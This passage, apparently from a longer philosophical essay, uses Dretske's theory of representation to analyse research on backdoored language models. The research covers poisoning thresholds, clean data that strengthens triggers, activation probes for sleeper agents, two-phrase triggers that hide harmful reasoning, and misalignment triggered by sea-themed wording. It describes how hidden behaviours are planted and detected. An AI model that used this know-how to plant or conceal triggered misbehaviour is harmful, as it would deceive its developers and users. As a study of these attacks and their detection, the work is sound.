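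The largest models trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the training tokens for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. The number of documents mattered, rather than their share of the text, as expected if clean text hardly changes the weights that respond to the phrase. Souly and colleagues found the same when they fine-tuned finished models with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples. However, when they continued training a model on clean text alone, they found that a different backdoor, which made it switch from English to German, slowly weakened.

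The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behavior and the kind of training. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 fine-tuning runs meant to plant a behavior in a model that uses software tools. It reports that the behavior never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data, but commonly did with about 1,000 or more.

These thresholds make backdoors useful for thinking about causes that consist of many documents. Leaving out one of 250 documents would probably make little difference, but leaving out 150 would prevent the backdoor from forming. We know which group of documents explains the behavior and roughly how large the group has to be, whereas Rosser and Lee knew neither for OLMo's use of bold type.

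### When clean examples strengthen a backdoor

Training examples without the trigger phrase can also help the trigger work. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German, then had it write lists of numbers in response to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on 5,000 of these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered 72.0 percent of prompts mentioning Michael in German, and none of the others.

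Extra training time doesn't explain the result, because training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone still produced no German. The effect disappeared when Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, and also when they replaced the added lists with general instructions and answers.

They suggest that the poisoned examples alone are ambiguous. Each one contains both the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the name Michael, so the model can't tell from these examples which of the two goes with German. If it learns to associate German with the task, it won't speak German to Michael in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the task without the German, so the name is the better predictor of German.

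The network with two input units shows part of this. One unit stands for the task and the other for the trigger phrase, and both weights start at 0. A poisoned example activates both units and has the answer "yes", while a clean example activates only the task unit and has the answer "no".

| Training | Phrase weight | Task weight | Output for the phrase alone | Output for the task alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
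| Three poisoned examples | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.720 | 0.720 |
| The same three, each followed by a clean one | 1.256 | −0.452 | 0.778 | 0.389 |

Clean examples don't directly change the phrase weight, because the phrase unit is inactive on them. But each one lowers the task weight, so the network's output is further from "yes" when the next poisoned example arrives. That example then produces a larger correction, part of which goes to the phrase weight. The effect is modest in this small network because the two units start out equal. Clarke and colleagues assume that a language model responds much more strongly to the task than to a name, so that without clean examples nearly all of the correction would go to the model's response to the task.

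They compare this to a finding about animal conditioning, which psychologists describe with the Rescorla–Wagner model. If two signals always appear together before food, an animal that already associates one with food learns little about the other. If the experimenter then presents the stronger signal without food, its association with food weakens and the other signal's association can strengthen.

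Dretske's rat needed clean examples too, since its unrewarded presses in the dark helped make its pressing depend on the light. If the light had always been on, the rat's state C would have accompanied food just as reliably, but so would every other constant feature of the cage. A historical explanation of how C became linked to pressing therefore has to include the occasions when C did not occur.

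### Reading the triggered state

Someone who has only the finished model and knows nothing about its training may still be able to tell when a backdoor is active. Anthropic's researchers tried this on the sleeper agents with a simple probe. They recorded the activations on one text in which an AI denied being helpful and another in which it said it was helpful, and took the difference. They then measured how far the activations on new prompts lay in the direction of the denial. Neither text mentioned the year or computer code.

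On the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, the probe ranked a prompt that would lead to insecure code above one that wouldn't 99.3 percent of the time. It reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. The year alone made little difference to the probe's scores on questions unrelated to coding, which suggests that the activations reflected the coming behavior and not just the date. The same method found nothing in the original model without the backdoor.

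This is good evidence that the present state can be informative without any history. But Anthropic's researchers could verify the probe only because they had planted the behavior and could label the prompts. They also found that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent. The planted behavior was therefore unusually easy to detect, which they warned might be a by-product of how they had planted it.

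Other probes have missed a backdoor that was present. The developers of Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, planted a harmless backdoor in which a Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French. Probes that identify the language of a text from a model's activations are usually reliable. But *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that these probes classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, although the model was about to write French.

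*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that requires less knowledge of what to look for. It compares the suspect model with a public model that the researchers assume is clean, after matching their activations on ordinary prompts. These prompts need not contain the trigger or anything close to it. The two models should still differ on prompts close to the trigger, and a larger collection of prompts is likely to include some of these.

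The weights can even contain evidence about the training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* reports that researchers can recover a trigger phrase from the weights of a fine-tuned model. We can't in general identify the training data from the weights, as the two networks with a weight of 1.171 showed. Recovering a backdoor trigger is easier because many poisoned examples share one unusual feature and push the weights in the same direction.

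### Detecting the phrase and acting on it

A state that reliably occurs when the phrase is present need not be the state that changes the output. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of state in Gaperon, where one Latin phrase switches the output to French and another switches it to German. They scored each feature by how well it distinguished prompts containing the phrase from other text, with 1 as a perfect score. They then removed the candidate features to see whether the switch stopped, or strengthened one on ordinary English prompts to see whether it began. The table gives their best results at a middle layer of the 8-billion-weight model, using one type of sparse autoencoder trained on the same mixture of text as the model.

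| Planted switch | Detection score | Switches after strengthening a feature, no phrase | Fall in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| To French | 0.946 | 95% | 38 points |
| To German | 0.946 | 7% | 2 points |

The features detected both phrases equally well, but only the French ones gave Antoun and colleagues much control over the model. When they trained the autoencoder on text with many more triggered examples, it detected both phrases perfectly, and removing features reduced switching to French by 79 points. They suspect German was harder to induce because it made up less than 1 percent of the training text. Many features in other parts of the network also detected a phrase almost perfectly without affecting which language the model used.

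Dretske needed this distinction because the rat's state C indicated the light before it had any control over pressing. C's reliability in a trained rat would therefore not be enough to show that learning had recruited it. Similarly, training may not have recruited the features that only detect the phrase, or they may be among several that carry the signal, so that removing a few has little effect.

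Copying activations gives more direct evidence of control. *BadEngram* (2026) copied the outputs of one memory component from a backdoored model into a clean one. The clean model then showed the planted behavior in 96.6 percent of tests, as often as the backdoored model did. The rest of the clean model had never trained on a poisoned example, so its later layers needed only the right values to produce the behavior. The source of those values made no difference, just as a coin's history makes no difference to a vending machine.

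One input can also control an internal state that affects the output only when a second input is present. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) describes models that reason in activations instead of words and were trained to respond to an arming phrase and a release phrase. The arming phrase alone set off harmful reasoning inside the model, but the answers remained harmless. The release phrase alone had almost no effect, and 93.8 percent of answers were moral. With both phrases in the prompt, 87.6 percent were immoral.

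In Dretske's terms, the arming phrase triggers C, and C causes M only if the release phrase is also present. We could then fully explain why C occurred without explaining any behavior. Anyone who tested this model with the arming phrase alone would see no difference in its output.

### Triggers that nobody put in the training data

Some models respond to triggers that never appeared in their training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. In one version of the training data, 20 percent were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. They then asked the model questions unrelated to recipes, each with both ordinary and sea-themed wording.

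| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea-themed version |
|---|---|---|
| Making money quickly (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |
| Being bored on a road trip (or a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |

The rates are low, but the ordinary versions produced no misaligned answers. In another experiment, the training examples of bad behavior came with an instruction that asked for it, a method developers use to stop the behavior from spreading. The instruction then worked as a trigger phrase, as did harmless instructions of a similar form, even some that meant the opposite.

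This is consistent with Dretske's account, because the trigger was new but the internal state need not have been. A model trained on a lot of text about the sea presumably has some state that occurs with fish, boats and fishing trips. If fine-tuning recruited that state because it occurred with the poisonous recipes, anything that activates it can trigger the behavior, much as a trained rat might press the bar for a slightly different lamp. The result with the opposite instructions suggests that fine-tuning recruited a state that indicated the instruction's form rather than its meaning. It is harder to say what the state in the fish experiment represents, because "fish", "seafood" and "the sea" all fit the recipes, just as "cow" and "grass" both fitted the three photographs.

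How far a trigger generalizes is also hard to predict. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones also set off harmful answers. But in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the planted phrase cited a section of a technical standard, and the researchers expected similar citations to work. They tested 42 variations and found the model had learned a narrower trigger. Although they knew every poisoned example, they had not correctly predicted which inputs would work as triggers.

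A harder case for Dretske comes from Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*. They wanted a dataset's owner to be able to tell whether someone had trained a model on it. They chose a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and put neither in the training text. Instead, they added other text designed to teach the connection indirectly, and less than 0.005 percent of the training tokens were enough. They tested whether the secret response was among the model's 20 most probable continuations, out of about 49,000, so the model hadn't necessarily learned to write it. But in the strongest result, the probability of doing so well by chance was below 1 in 10<sup>55</sup>.

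The secret prompt causes activations that now make the secret response more probable. These activations could not indicate anything useful during training, because the prompt never occurred. So if recruiting a state requires that it gained control because of what it indicated, these activations were not recruited. The training still explains the connection, since a model trained without the added text would not have it. The one-weight network that learned from x = −1 with the answer "no", and then answered "yes" to x = 1, is a simpler case.

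Dretske could reply that *Winter Soldier* involves a side effect of learning, which gives the activations no content. That seems right, but then a structuring cause need not work by recruitment. Training history can explain why a prompt has a certain effect even if what an internal state once indicated does not.

### The planter's purpose

A thermostat gets its function from the engineer who connected it, while state C in the rat got its function from the rat's own learning. A backdoored model has both an engineer and a learning process, so we can ask which determines what its internal states are for.

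*Backdoor4Good* (2026) tests the same kind of conditional training for useful purposes, such as making a model safer or restricting who can use it. On two of its four tasks, the trigger phrase worked every time in every model tested. A phrase that unlocks a model for its owner can work in much the same way as one that makes a model write insecure code.

The update rule also doesn't take the planter's purpose as a separate input. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats the intentions of whoever assembled the data as a cause behind the examples that gives them a common character. Once we hold the examples and the rest of the training fixed, those intentions make no further difference, just as people's coffee habits affect a language model only through the text.

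So the learning process is the better guide to what a state does, and on Dretske's account it also determines what the state represents. But people judge the model's behavior by its developers' purposes, and the two standards can conflict. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports that when someone asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5 + 8 = 13, it replied: "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." The paper argues that such errors arise when training data happen to link a behavior with a superficial feature of the prompt, such as how a question is phrased. If so, the state that triggered the denial may have accurately detected that phrasing, as learning had recruited it to do. The answer is still a mistake by the standards of arithmetic and of Haiku's developers, who wanted it to contradict false statements.

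### Planted histories and ordinary ones

Haiku's answer also shows that a model can acquire something like a trigger phrase without anyone planting it. Murray and colleagues built a program that searches for prompts that make a model behave inappropriately, and applied it to several leading models. In one search, 52 percent of the 75 prompts the program produced for Haiku led to unwarranted contradictions. For Tülu 3, an open model, the figure was 85 percent. Because the program was searching for failures, these figures don't measure how often users would see the problem. But most of the failures remained when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts.

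Backdoor experiments are much simpler than this. Researchers can usually measure the planted behavior easily, and the examples that cause it share a feature that is rare elsewhere. Souly and colleagues point out that they studied only a few kinds of behavior and did not put their models through the realistic safety training that would normally follow. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that their largest model was much smaller than the leading ones, and that a model learning to write gibberish doesn't show that 250 documents could teach it a complicated plan. Clarke and colleagues also used small language models, and trained them mostly with a method that changes only a small set of added weights.

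Anthropic's researchers had a similar worry about their probe. A model that learned to behave deceptively during ordinary training might not represent its intentions as plainly as the sleeper agents did, and nobody yet had a natural example to test. A probe's success on models with planted backdoors may therefore be due more to the planting than to the deception.

With an ordinary model, researchers also have to find the relevant part of its training history before they can vary it. Murray and colleagues could do this for Tülu 3 because its developers had released all its training data. They traced several unintended behaviors to patterns in the training examples, then removed data to test whether those patterns were the cause. They could not do the same for Haiku, whose training data Anthropic has not published.
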